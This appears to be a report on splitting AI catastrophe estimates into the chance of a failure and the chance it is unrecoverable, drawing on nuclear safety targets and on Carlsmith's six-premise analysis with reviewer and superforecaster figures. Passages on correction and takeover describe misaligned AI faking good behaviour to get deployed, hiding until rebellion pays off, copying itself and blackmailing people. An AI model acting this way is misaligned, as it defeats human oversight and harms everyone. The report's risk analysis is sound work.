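# Separating the chance of an AI failure from the chance that it cannot be undone

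## The chance of a failure and the chance that it cannot be undone

People usually estimate catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as a single probability, such as a 5% or 20% chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad, often without saying by when. People in the field call this figure a p(doom). One common worry behind it is that a misaligned agent, an AI system that plans and acts towards goals its developers did not intend, could gain power that people cannot take back.

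A figure of this kind combines the chance of a serious failure with the chance that, if one happens, nobody can repair the damage. Estimating the two requires different evidence. The chance of a failure depends most on how companies train, test and deploy AI systems, while the chance of recovery depends more on how societies respond to disasters and on what an AI system could do to stop them responding.

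### The identity

Let F stand for a stated failure by a stated date, and U for an unrecoverable outcome. Probability theory then gives

P(U) = P(F) × P(U given F) + P(U without F)

P(F) is the occurrence probability, the chance that the failure happens by the date. P(U given F) is the conditional lethality, the chance that the world never recovers if the failure happens. The name is slightly loose, since some unrecoverable outcomes kill nobody. Conditional lethality is the extreme end of the failure's conditional severity, which covers the full range of harm the failure may do. The last term covers futures that become unrecoverable without F, for instance because people gradually hand decisions over to machines without any disaster occurring. Leaving this term out of an estimate is equivalent to setting it to zero.

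Failure and recovery are almost certainly not independent, and the identity does not assume that they are. If the failure happens, safeguards were probably weak, and the same weakness may hamper the recovery. So P(U given F) has to describe the world after that failure. Multiplying P(F) by a chance of U based on a general impression of how resilient people are gives the wrong answer, probably one that is too low.

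### Where to make the cut

F is the intermediate event used to split an estimate into two parts, and the mathematics does not determine which event to choose. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an unrecoverable outcome at 5% and thinks that every route to it passes through enormous damage. She can split that estimate in different ways without changing her view of the world. If F is an AI failure that costs a trillion dollars, she might give it a 40% chance, which makes the conditional lethality 12.5%. If F is an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity, she might give it a 10% chance, which makes the conditional lethality 50%. If F is the unrecoverable outcome itself, the two numbers are 5% and 100%, and the split adds no information.

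The pattern arises because a more severe event is rarer, so the same 5% is divided by a smaller number. It can fail when some unrecoverable futures don't involve the severe event. Suppose two of the forecaster's five percentage points come from a quiet loss of control that costs trillions but kills few people. If the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, those two points move into the last term of the identity, and the conditional lethality is 30% instead of 50%. If nearly all unrecoverable futures killed few people, a threshold based on deaths could even produce a lower conditional lethality than one based on money.

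So two people who quote conditional lethalities of 10% and 80% may not disagree about anything, because they may be counting different events as the failure.

### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

The chance that a failure cannot be undone (U) needs as much care as the chance of the failure itself (F). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes several endpoints that public debate tends to treat as one.

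The narrowest meaning is that every human dies. A disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors falls short of this. Anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors, who live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

In a permanent loss of control, nearly all humans lose any real influence over what happens, a condition called disempowerment, and have no realistic way to regain it. They might remain numerous and even prosperous. Delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people delegate all the time and keep the means to change their minds.

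In the broadest meaning, the future loses most of the value it could have held. Philosophers call this an existential catastrophe. As Sienicki and Sienicki recount, Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covered both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. A collapse of civilization would count if the survivors could never rebuild. It is less clear that extinction always counts, because some writers allow that descendants or other successors of humanity might carry on what matters. This meaning also requires a judgement about what makes a future good, which is mostly unnecessary for the other two.

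One failure can therefore have three conditional lethalities, and adding them can count the same outcome twice. For example, a catastrophe might carry a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses control. If the 30% includes extinction, the chance of at least one of these outcomes is 30%. If it includes only outcomes in which humanity survives, the chance is 40%. From here on, "unrecoverable" means extinction or a permanent loss of control.

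Permanence is also hard to establish. An observer in 2100 could check whether people had recovered by then. Showing that they never will requires explaining why every possible way of recovering would remain unavailable, and a long disruption is not enough to establish that.

### Two people who both say 5%

Ruth and Omar both put the chance of an unrecoverable outcome at 5%. They agree on the definition of F and on the date, and both set the last term of the identity to zero. Ruth gets her 5% from a 50% chance of failure and a conditional lethality of 10%, while Omar gets his from 6.25% and 80%.

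| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Failure happens | 50% | 6.25% |
| Unrecoverable, given the failure | 10% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Failure with recovery | 45% | 1.25% |
| No failure | 50% | 93.75% |

Ruth and Omar both put the overall risk at 5%, so a survey that asked only for that figure would record them as agreeing, though they expect the decade to go very differently. Ruth thinks a serious failure is as likely as not, and that people will probably recover from it. Omar doesn't expect a serious failure, but thinks that if one happened, people would probably not recover. Just after a failure, before anyone knew how it would end, Ruth's estimate of the risk would rise from 5% to 10% and Omar's from 5% to 80%.

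Ruth and Omar should look for different things. Ruth has good reason to expect a warning shot, a visible failure that people contain and that shows a worse one to be possible. On her numbers, a recovered failure is nine times as likely as an unrecoverable one, so she should give much of her attention to incident reports, emergency powers and plans for acting quickly after a first disaster. On Omar's numbers, an unrecoverable failure is four times as likely as a recovered one, so waiting for the first disaster before taking serious action would usually mean acting too late. He has to rely on evidence available before any failure, such as how systems behave in controlled tests and how well safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them.

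Events could also help a third person decide between them. Someone who began by thinking Ruth and Omar equally likely to be right, and then saw a failure followed by a recovery, should favour Ruth by 36 to 1, the ratio of 45% to 1.25%. Years without any failure would favour Omar, but by less than 2 to 1.

Prevention that halves the chance of failure and recovery work that halves the conditional lethality would each bring the total risk down to 2.5% for both Ruth and Omar. The effects differ when measured per percentage point. Each point that prevention takes off the chance of failure removes 0.1 points of unrecoverable risk for Ruth and 0.8 for Omar, while each point off the conditional lethality removes 0.5 points for Ruth and about 0.06 for Omar. Which measure matters depends on how hard the reductions are to achieve, and the two probabilities don't show that. Lowering the conditional lethality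 from Omar's 80% to 40% might be easy, if nobody has yet tried the obvious things, or it might be impossible.

Prevention has an extra benefit in Ruth's world because it also averts many disasters that people would have survived. Her 10% is the chance that a single failure is unrecoverable. If seven failures each independently had that chance, at least one of them would more likely than not be unrecoverable. This assumes the chance stays at 10%, but it could fall if people learn from each failure or rise if each failure leaves them weaker.

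### Core damage and containment

Nuclear regulators have used a split like this for decades, with damage to the reactor core as the intermediate event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines core damage as harm to the fuel bad enough that the radioactive material it gives off could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Whether the material escapes depends largely on the containment, a sealed structure around the reactor that serves as the last barrier after the fuel's metal cladding and the walls of the cooling system.

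The official targets limit the two chances separately. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor, and the containment should fail in no more than about one in ten core-damage accidents. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the agency came to set two targets. In 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that fuel melts much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple simultaneous failures made the calculation too uncertain. A limit on what happens after a melt gives some protection if the estimate of how often melts occur is wrong. In 1993 the committee added that paired targets could keep a plant from having excellent core protection but a marginal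 containment.

These targets are benchmarks rather than licensing requirements. In 2012 the commissioners approved dropping the conditional target for new reactors once they load fuel, and using the frequency of large early releases instead. NRC guidance for new designs also sets a goal of less than one large release in a million reactor-years. That is ten times stricter than the product of the other two targets, one in 100,000. The figures can differ because a containment can fail without a large release.

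Ruth and Omar have real counterparts among American power plants. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a 1990 study of five plants, put the chance of early containment failure after core damage at about 1% for two pressurized-water reactors, Surry and Zion, and at about 50% and 56% for two boiling-water reactors, Grand Gulf and Peach Bottom. But the study expected the boiling-water plants, which have more ways of getting water to the core, to suffer core damage less often. In absolute terms, accidents in which the containment failed early or radioactive material bypassed it were about equally frequent for the two types. The conditional figures were also sensitive to assumptions. When the analysts removed one mechanism at Peach Bottom, molten debris burning through the steel shell, the figure fell from 56% to 20%.

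According to the NRC, more recent estimates average about 5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years across 61 American reactors, and about 4 large early releases per million reactor-years across 55. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that roughly 8% of core-damage accidents would lead to a large early release. That percentage is this report's calculation, not the NRC's, and is only approximate because the two sets of reactors differ.

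Two accidents show how much the outcome can vary after a reactor core is severely damaged. The containment held at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the structures around the Chernobyl reactor failed early in the 1986 accident. Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island (own calculation from the NRC's estimates of the two releases).

The choice of intermediate event matters for reactors too. Core damage is a milder state than core melt, and at Three Mile Island the first fuel damage came about 40 minutes before the first melting. An analyst who uses core melt as the intermediate event will report a rarer event and, usually, a worse outlook once it has happened. Some assessments have ignored the difference, on the grounds that operators have little realistic chance of stopping the accident in so short a time.

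A purely conditional target can also mislead. When the commissioners accepted the one-in-ten figure for new designs in 1990, they insisted that it must not discourage prevention. Ruth's 50% chance of failure consists of 45 percentage points for recoverable failures and 5 for unrecoverable ones. Suppose that better safeguards remove 40 of the 45 points and 1 of the 5. The chance of any failure falls from 50% to 9%, and the total risk of an unrecoverable outcome falls from 5% to 4%. Yet conditional lethality rises from 10% to 44%, because the safeguards prevent a larger share of the recoverable failures than of the unrecoverable ones. Anyone who looked only at conditional lethality would therefore reject safeguards that reduce both risks.

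Reactor analysts, unlike anyone studying AI catastrophe, can draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation and on failure records for pumps, valves and generators. Even so, their ranges for the frequency of core damage typically span a factor of ten or more, and usually leave out scenarios in which someone tries to cause the accident.

### The same split written out for AI

Sienicki and Sienicki apply this kind of accounting to AI. They take as their intermediate event a "civilization-scale catastrophe" in which AI plays a part, and write C for it. E stands for reaching any of three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, or permanent disempowerment. Their formula is

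P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints, given the catastrophe. So 1 − Q is the conditional lethality under a broader definition of U, one that includes irreversible collapse. Surviving is not enough to count towards Q. People must also keep, or be able to regain, a working civilization and a real say in its direction.

The formula is the earlier identity in different notation, and the paper presents it only as accounting. The conditions attached to it make it useful. Both events must belong to the same set of imagined futures, with the same definitions and time limits, so an analyst cannot take P(C) from one forecast and Q from another that defines the catastrophe differently. The analyst must also keep the last term unless they argue that it is zero. A high value of 1 − Q does not show that the catastrophe causes the permanent loss,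 since the two might only occur together; showing causation requires a separate account of how one leads to the other. The paper also makes the regulators' point that preventing the more recoverable catastrophes can raise 1 − Q while the overall risk falls.

It then declines to give any numbers, explaining that its authors have no calibrated way to turn factors such as a system's capability, its autonomy and the weakness of safeguards into a probability of catastrophe. This is defensible, but it leaves open whether the risk from AI is more like Ruth's or Omar's. Other writers do give numbers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, divides the path to disaster into six premises and assigns each a probability.

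## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and other chain models

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get the chance that all six hold. One premise describes a very large failure that people might still correct, so his estimate can be divided into an occurrence probability and a conditional lethality, although he doesn't do this himself.

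### The six premises

Premise 1 is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those objectives. In 2021 Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability, based on his own view of AI progress, his colleagues' research and expert opinion.

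Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith gives it 80%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness seem so useful for the work people want AI to do, such as running companies. Most of the other 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work without planning in this sense.

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a 40% probability. It says that developers will find it much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Only the situations a system actually meets after deployment count, so it doesn't have to be safe in every conceivable situation. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many problems. A system might fake good behaviour to get deployed, but he thinks that this requires a fairly specific set of incentives and that developers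 will be looking out for it.

Carlsmith gives 65% to premise 4, that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. He suggests counting the impact as high if the total damage exceeds $1 trillion (in 2021 dollars). If premises 2 and 3 are true, developers can probably build systems that are both misaligned and tempting to use. He expects less responsible developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. However, people may act on earlier warnings, the systems may have limited abilities, and nearly everyone has strong reasons to avoid mistakes this expensive.

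Carlsmith assigns 40% to premise 5, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He assigns 95% to premise 6, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The running products in the table are this report's own calculations from his credences.

| Premise | Credence | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
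| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Much harder to build safely than to build attractively | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Cutting the estimate after premise 4

Premise 4 is the natural intermediate event because it is the last point in the chain at which humanity might still recover. The first four credences multiply to an occurrence probability of 13.5%, and the last two to a conditional lethality of 38%. Carlsmith publishes neither figure; both are calculated here from his credences.

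These numbers put him between Ruth and Omar, the two imaginary forecasters who also arrived at 5%. His credences imply an 8.4% probability of a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of existential catastrophe, and a 5.1% probability of one that leads to it. A first disaster would therefore probably be survivable, but only by a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Someone who shared all his credences and then saw the kind of failure he describes should raise their estimate of existential risk from 5% to 38%.

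The split also shows which number each disagreement affects. For example, a reader who now considers premise 1, on timelines, certain would raise the occurrence probability to 20.8% and the total to 7.9%, but would leave the conditional lethality at 38%. The 38% stays the same only if the news about timelines has no bearing on recovery. If APS systems arrive early because progress is very fast, recovery may also be harder, and premise 5 should go up as well.

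These figures are all imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He reports no comparable range for the 38%.

### How correction could work, and how it could fail

The case for premise 5 depends on what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. Sometimes this is easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, especially since the system, unlike nuclear contamination, may be trying to avoid removal.

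Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without the sudden jump in AI capabilities that earlier writers often imagined, perhaps with one system repeatedly improving itself. But he thinks faster growth would make failures harder to correct. People would have less time to learn from small failures before they faced large ones, and they would be trying to learn during a period of general upheaval. A six-month lead would also be worth more to a company or a misaligned system, because six months would bring more progress.

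If growth is slower, Carlsmith expects warning shots. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging what they can get away with, so people should catch some of them lying, breaking out of contained environments or taking resources without permission. He doubts that this will be enough. Developers may recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer even if the systems are no safer, and people could wrongly conclude that the problem has been solved. Some developers may continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they think the risk is lower. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly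 agreed on the problem from the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem decades later.

Warning shots affect both the chance of a failure and the chance that it cannot be undone. Carlsmith cites them as a reason to doubt premise 4, since people who respond well to early warnings may never suffer a trillion-dollar failure. If the failure does happen, the response to earlier warnings was probably inadequate, or there were no warnings. The 40% for premise 5 therefore applies to a world where correction has probably already failed at least once.

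After that, the outcome depends on a contest for power. Humanity could lose to one dominant system or to many competing systems, much as chimpanzees have little say over their future although no single human rules the world. A system's chances depend on how its abilities compare with those of its opponents. A system that outperforms every individual human at some tasks may still be weaker than a government or a large company with its own AI. Extra computing power would let it run many copies of itself, but factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and new weapons or other technologies may require laboratories and experiments that are hard to hide. But its copies might coordinate far better than people do, and it could hire, persuade or blackmail people to work for it. The more of the world's infrastructure is automated, the less human help it would need.

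Failures could also set off corrective feedback, in which each incident leads to stronger safeguards. Carlsmith finds it plausible that people will contain a series of increasingly serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough incident might lead to bans that previously seemed impossible. He cites several countries' cutbacks in nuclear power after accidents and the widespread refusal to clone humans.

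This process can break down even when capabilities grow gradually. If safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, the cautious developers who adopt them fall behind, including those trying to use trustworthy AI against the untrustworthy kind. Some misaligned systems may also behave well for a long time after deployment because rebellion isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. If other systems then disrupt society badly enough, rebellion may become worth the risk, and the hidden systems may act too. This matters for conditional lethality because the first failure could cause later ones, which would hit a society already busy with the first.

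Carlsmith doesn't give separate probabilities to these considerations. He calls the gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of everyone "very big", but he also thinks that a world which has reached the first is in a dire position. His 40% takes both points into account. In his 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he calls the move from high-impact failures to full disempowerment "an extra step", which is a good reason to estimate its probability separately.

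### Premise 6 as a judgement of value

The first five premises are predictions. Some are vague, but an observer in 2070 could in principle say roughly whether they had come true, except for whether the disempowerment was permanent. Premise 6 depends on a judgment about what makes a future good. Two people could agree that AI systems held all real power and that humans would never regain it, and agree on everything those systems would go on to do, yet disagree about whether this was a catastrophe.

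Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Whether disempowerment meets that definition depends partly on what the AI systems want and whether they are conscious. Carlsmith rejects the hopeful view that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same goals because those goals are right. He argues that a system built to lose at chess would not, on becoming more intelligent, see that it ought to try to win. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI systems might cooperate with weaker parties for strategic reasons, or that their own lives might go well, though he doesn't pursue either very far. He also thinks sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but wants people to choose this knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

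Permanent disempowerment already counts as an unrecoverable outcome under the definition used here, so Carlsmith's conditional lethality is the 40% of premise 5 alone, and his total is 5.4%. The 38% also includes premise 6, his judgement of value. The difference is tiny for him, but someone who accepted his first five credences and gave premise 6 only 50% would report a total risk of 2.7%. A reader who saw only the totals might think the two expected different events.

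### A threshold in dollars

Carlsmith offers the trillion-dollar threshold only as a rough marker of high impact, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites estimates of about $770 billion for the cost of the Chernobyl accident and about $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone. Societies have already survived losses well above the threshold, so the main reason to doubt recovery is that powerful misaligned systems would be at large and the safeguards against them would have failed, rather than the size of the financial loss.

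A monetary threshold also covers very different events. AI systems could cross it by emptying bank accounts around the world without killing anyone, or by killing millions of people. The chance that the failure leads to existential catastrophe might well differ between the two cases, and 38% is an average over both. That figure therefore isn't comparable with a forecast conditional on the death of a tenth of humanity, and Carlsmith's credences can't be used to convert one into the other.

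The damage is also added up across incidents, so it could come from one attack or from hundreds of incidents over several decades, each of which people contained. In the second case, the failure would have no single date, and people would have had a lot of practice at correcting problems.

At the opposite extreme, people might have no time to recover. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. If they did little visible damage until they were secure, people would discover the failure at about the same time as the permanent loss. Such cases raise the average chance that a failure can't be undone, but they aren't evidence that people are bad at recovering from visible disasters.

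Another difficulty is the 2070 deadline, which may make 38% too low as an estimate of the chance that a failure before then eventually proves unrecoverable. If the failure came in 2068 and people lost the ensuing struggle in 2075, premise 4 would be true and premise 5 false. The 60% chance that premise 5 is false therefore covers both full recoveries and struggles still under way in 2070. It could also cover arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems they can't remove. Carlsmith considers this possible but doubts it would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep adding to their power.

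### Routes outside the chain

The product of the six credences is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, as Carlsmith says. Somebody might build APS systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2. A developer might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or a system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition of APS might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

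The same reasoning makes 13.5% a lower bound on the occurrence probability, since many of the omitted routes would also cause a trillion dollars of damage. Their effect on conditional lethality depends on how recoverable the failures are. Suppose these routes add 1.5 points to the risk of catastrophe. If failures on them are as recoverable as those in the chain, they also add about 4 points to the chance of failure, and the conditional lethality stays at 38%. If every failure on them is unrecoverable, they add only 1.5 points to the chance of failure, and the conditional lethality rises to 44% (own arithmetic). Carlsmith gives no information that would settle which case is closer to the truth.

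### The three-premise version and the lost split

An appendix contains a shorter argument, which Carlsmith wrote partly to check whether the number of premises was driving the result. The first premise is again that APS systems become feasible, at 65%. The second is that safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. He puts this at 35%, slightly lower than in the longer version, because the shorter argument no longer assumes strong incentives. The third, at 20%, is that misaligned systems, once deployed, disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%.

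That 20% merges premises 4, 5 and 6, so it doesn't separate the chance of a large failure from the chance that the failure is permanent. It could come from a 65% chance of a trillion-dollar failure with a conditional lethality of 31%, or from a 25% chance with a conditional lethality of 80%. The agreement between the two versions is some reassurance about the total, but it doesn't support the 38%, because the shorter version doesn't estimate that probability separately.

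In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without publishing new credences for the premises. The total would be just over 10% if he had become more pessimistic only about failures happening and raised the occurrence probability to 27%, or only about recovery and raised the conditional lethality to about 76%. Shorter timelines could explain only part of the change, because setting premise 1 to 100% and leaving the other credences unchanged brings the six-premise product to just 7.9%. The rest would have to come from other premises or from routes outside the chain.

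Carlsmith doesn't appear to have published a new split since then. *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a 2023 outline of his *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, gives a total above 10% by 2070 but no probabilities for the steps. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline and isn't explicitly limited to power-seeking, so it may not refer to the same quantity. His 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* mentions extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10%, but only as made-up inputs to a simple model of a race between two countries.

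### Other chain models

Carlsmith's chain can be split into the chance of a failure and the chance that it cannot be undone, because one of its steps is a large failure that might stop short of permanent disempowerment. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a model with no such step. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Analysts also use fault trees for nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

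Their tree has six conditions, all of which must hold. Three give an AI system what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely: it must be possible for AI to improve itself to superintelligence, someone must build a system that can begin the process, and containment must fail. The other three lead the system to use that advantage catastrophically: human efforts to give it safe goals fail, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

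Barrett and Baum's tree has no separate step for recovery. Containment in the tree means preventing the AI system from gaining the advantage, whereas containment at a reactor limits the harm after the core is damaged. Once the system has the advantage, only deterrence remains, and they cite Bostrom's argument that such a system would be impossible to deter. In one part of the model, they also assume that people can no longer make the system's goals safe once it has become superintelligent. The interventions they model do not include containment measures that the rest of society might take, as opposed to those built into AI systems.

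Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't catastrophic in itself. An AI that took over and then treated people well would not count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives 95% to nearly the opposite claim. Under Barrett and Baum's assumption, the chance of catastrophe after an AI gains a decisive advantage depends on its goals and on deterrence. If permanent loss of control itself counts as the unrecoverable outcome, that chance is 100%, provided the AI uses its advantage to take and keep control.

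*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control with an even shorter chain. The chain runs from a hazard, superintelligent AI, to an event in which the AI makes bioweapons and drones, and then to human extinction. The main safeguard is to halt development before superintelligent AI exists. The model has no branch in which the attack happens and some people survive, so it can't be used to estimate a conditional lethality below 100%.

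Kaj Sotala comes closer to separating failure from permanence. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a major one, which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe but need not be enough to rule the world. An AI system that acts too early, for example, might kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over. It might not even want to take over, only to gain more freedom of action or protect itself from more powerful AI systems. Sotala therefore argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) that looking only at decisive advantages may miss serious dangers. He also stresses that there are many separate routes to disaster and that any one of them would be enough. This is another reason to treat the product of a single chain as a lower bound.

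Sotala's two levels, major and decisive advantage, describe what an AI system can do, so they don't correspond exactly to whether a failure happens and whether it is permanent. A system with only a major advantage might still cause extinction, for instance by releasing a pathogen it couldn't control. In his example of hundreds of millions of deaths, most of humanity would be alive and no AI system would yet rule the world, but the two levels don't include a separate step for whether the survivors could then regain control.

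## How reviewers and superforecasters answered the same six premises

Carlsmith's implied 38% is one person's judgement, but other people have also assigned probabilities to the same six premises. Open Philanthropy collected reviews of his report, twelve of which are public. It also gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to ask nearly the same questions of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The reviewers disagreed widely about both the chance of a trillion-dollar failure and the chance that it would be permanent. As a group, the superforecasters were close to Carlsmith on the chance of the failure but far below him on the chance that people would never recover from it.

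### The reviewers

Ten of the twelve reviewers gave their names. They include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, and the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The two anonymous reviewers are an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team.

Most reviewers filled in a questionnaire that asked for a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. It also listed Carlsmith's numbers, so the answers are not independent of his. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, adopted three of his six numbers unchanged. Ben Garfinkel, in a response also titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, answered all six but would rather have skipped premise 4. Nate Soares (2021), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research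 Institute (MIRI), mainly discussed Carlsmith's three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but also put quick numbers on all six premises.

The table splits each set of answers after premise 4. The products in the first and third columns of figures were calculated for this report, and the last column gives each person's stated total.

| | Trillion-dollar failure (premises 1–4) | Permanent disempowerment, given the failure (premise 5) | Existential catastrophe, given the failure (premises 5–6) | Stated total |
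|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 73% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 47% | 95% | 93% | 65% |
| Lifland | 39% | 80% | 76% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 25% | 50% | 45% | 12% |
| Nanda | 14% | 64% | 63% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 40% | 38% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Software engineer | 3.6% | 90% | 63% | 2% |
| Wallace | 2.3% | 75% | no answer to premise 6 | 2% |
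| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 30% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | no answer to premise 3 | far below 1% | far below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Across the ten complete sets of answers, the median occurrence probability is about 12% and the median conditional lethality is about 54%. Carlsmith's conditional lethality of 38% is below the group's median. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, and several of the reviewers already worked on AI risk, so the medians are weak evidence of how informed people in general would answer.

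### Where the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith

Good Judgment's exercise began in September 2022, when 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then posted them on a platform where forecasters could challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters joined. In May 2023 everyone could update their forecasts a final time. The published figure for each question is the median of the last forecasts.

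| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

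The May 2023 medians imply an occurrence probability of 10.4%, against Carlsmith's 13.5%, and a conditional lethality of 2%, against his 38%. Carlsmith's occurrence probability is about 1.3 times theirs, and his conditional lethality is 19 times theirs. Because the two numbers multiply, logarithms give a fair way to divide up the gap:

log(38/2) ÷ [log(13.5/10.4) + log(38/2)] ≈ 92%

So about 92% of the disagreement concerns what happens after the failure (own arithmetic, like the other shares below).

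The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when asked directly for the total, they said 1%. If their 10.4% probability of occurrence is right, a total of 1% implies a conditional lethality of 9.6%, and the share of their gap with Carlsmith that concerns recovery falls to 84%. If their conditional lethality of 2% is right instead, their probability of occurrence would have to be 50%, much higher than Carlsmith's, and recovery would account for more than the whole gap.

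Some of this gap comes from a disagreement about values, since the superforecasters gave premise 6 only 40%. Without premise 6, the conditional lethality is 5% for the superforecasters and 40% for Carlsmith, and this difference still accounts for 89% of the remaining gap.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agreed on the chance of failure because two disagreements roughly cancelled out. The superforecasters put the chance that the first three premises would all hold at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave premise 4 less than half his probability. They expected powerful systems that are hard to align, but doubted that those systems would do great damage, let alone permanent damage.

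The 92% also depends on how one combines the answers, because medians taken one premise at a time need not match any actual person's views. For the 20 of 21 superforecasters who gave complete answers in 2022, calculating each person's two figures first and then taking medians gives an occurrence probability of 2.7% and a conditional lethality of 5.3%. On those numbers, only 55% of the gap with Carlsmith concerns recovery, or 41% without premise 6, compared with 74% and 71% when the medians for the same round are taken premise by premise. The results differ because nine of the 20 gave 10% or less to at least one of the first four premises, but not all to the same one. The claim that superforecasters mainly disagree with Carlsmith about recovery therefore fits their group medians better than their individual answers.

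### Reasons for high and low answers on premise 5

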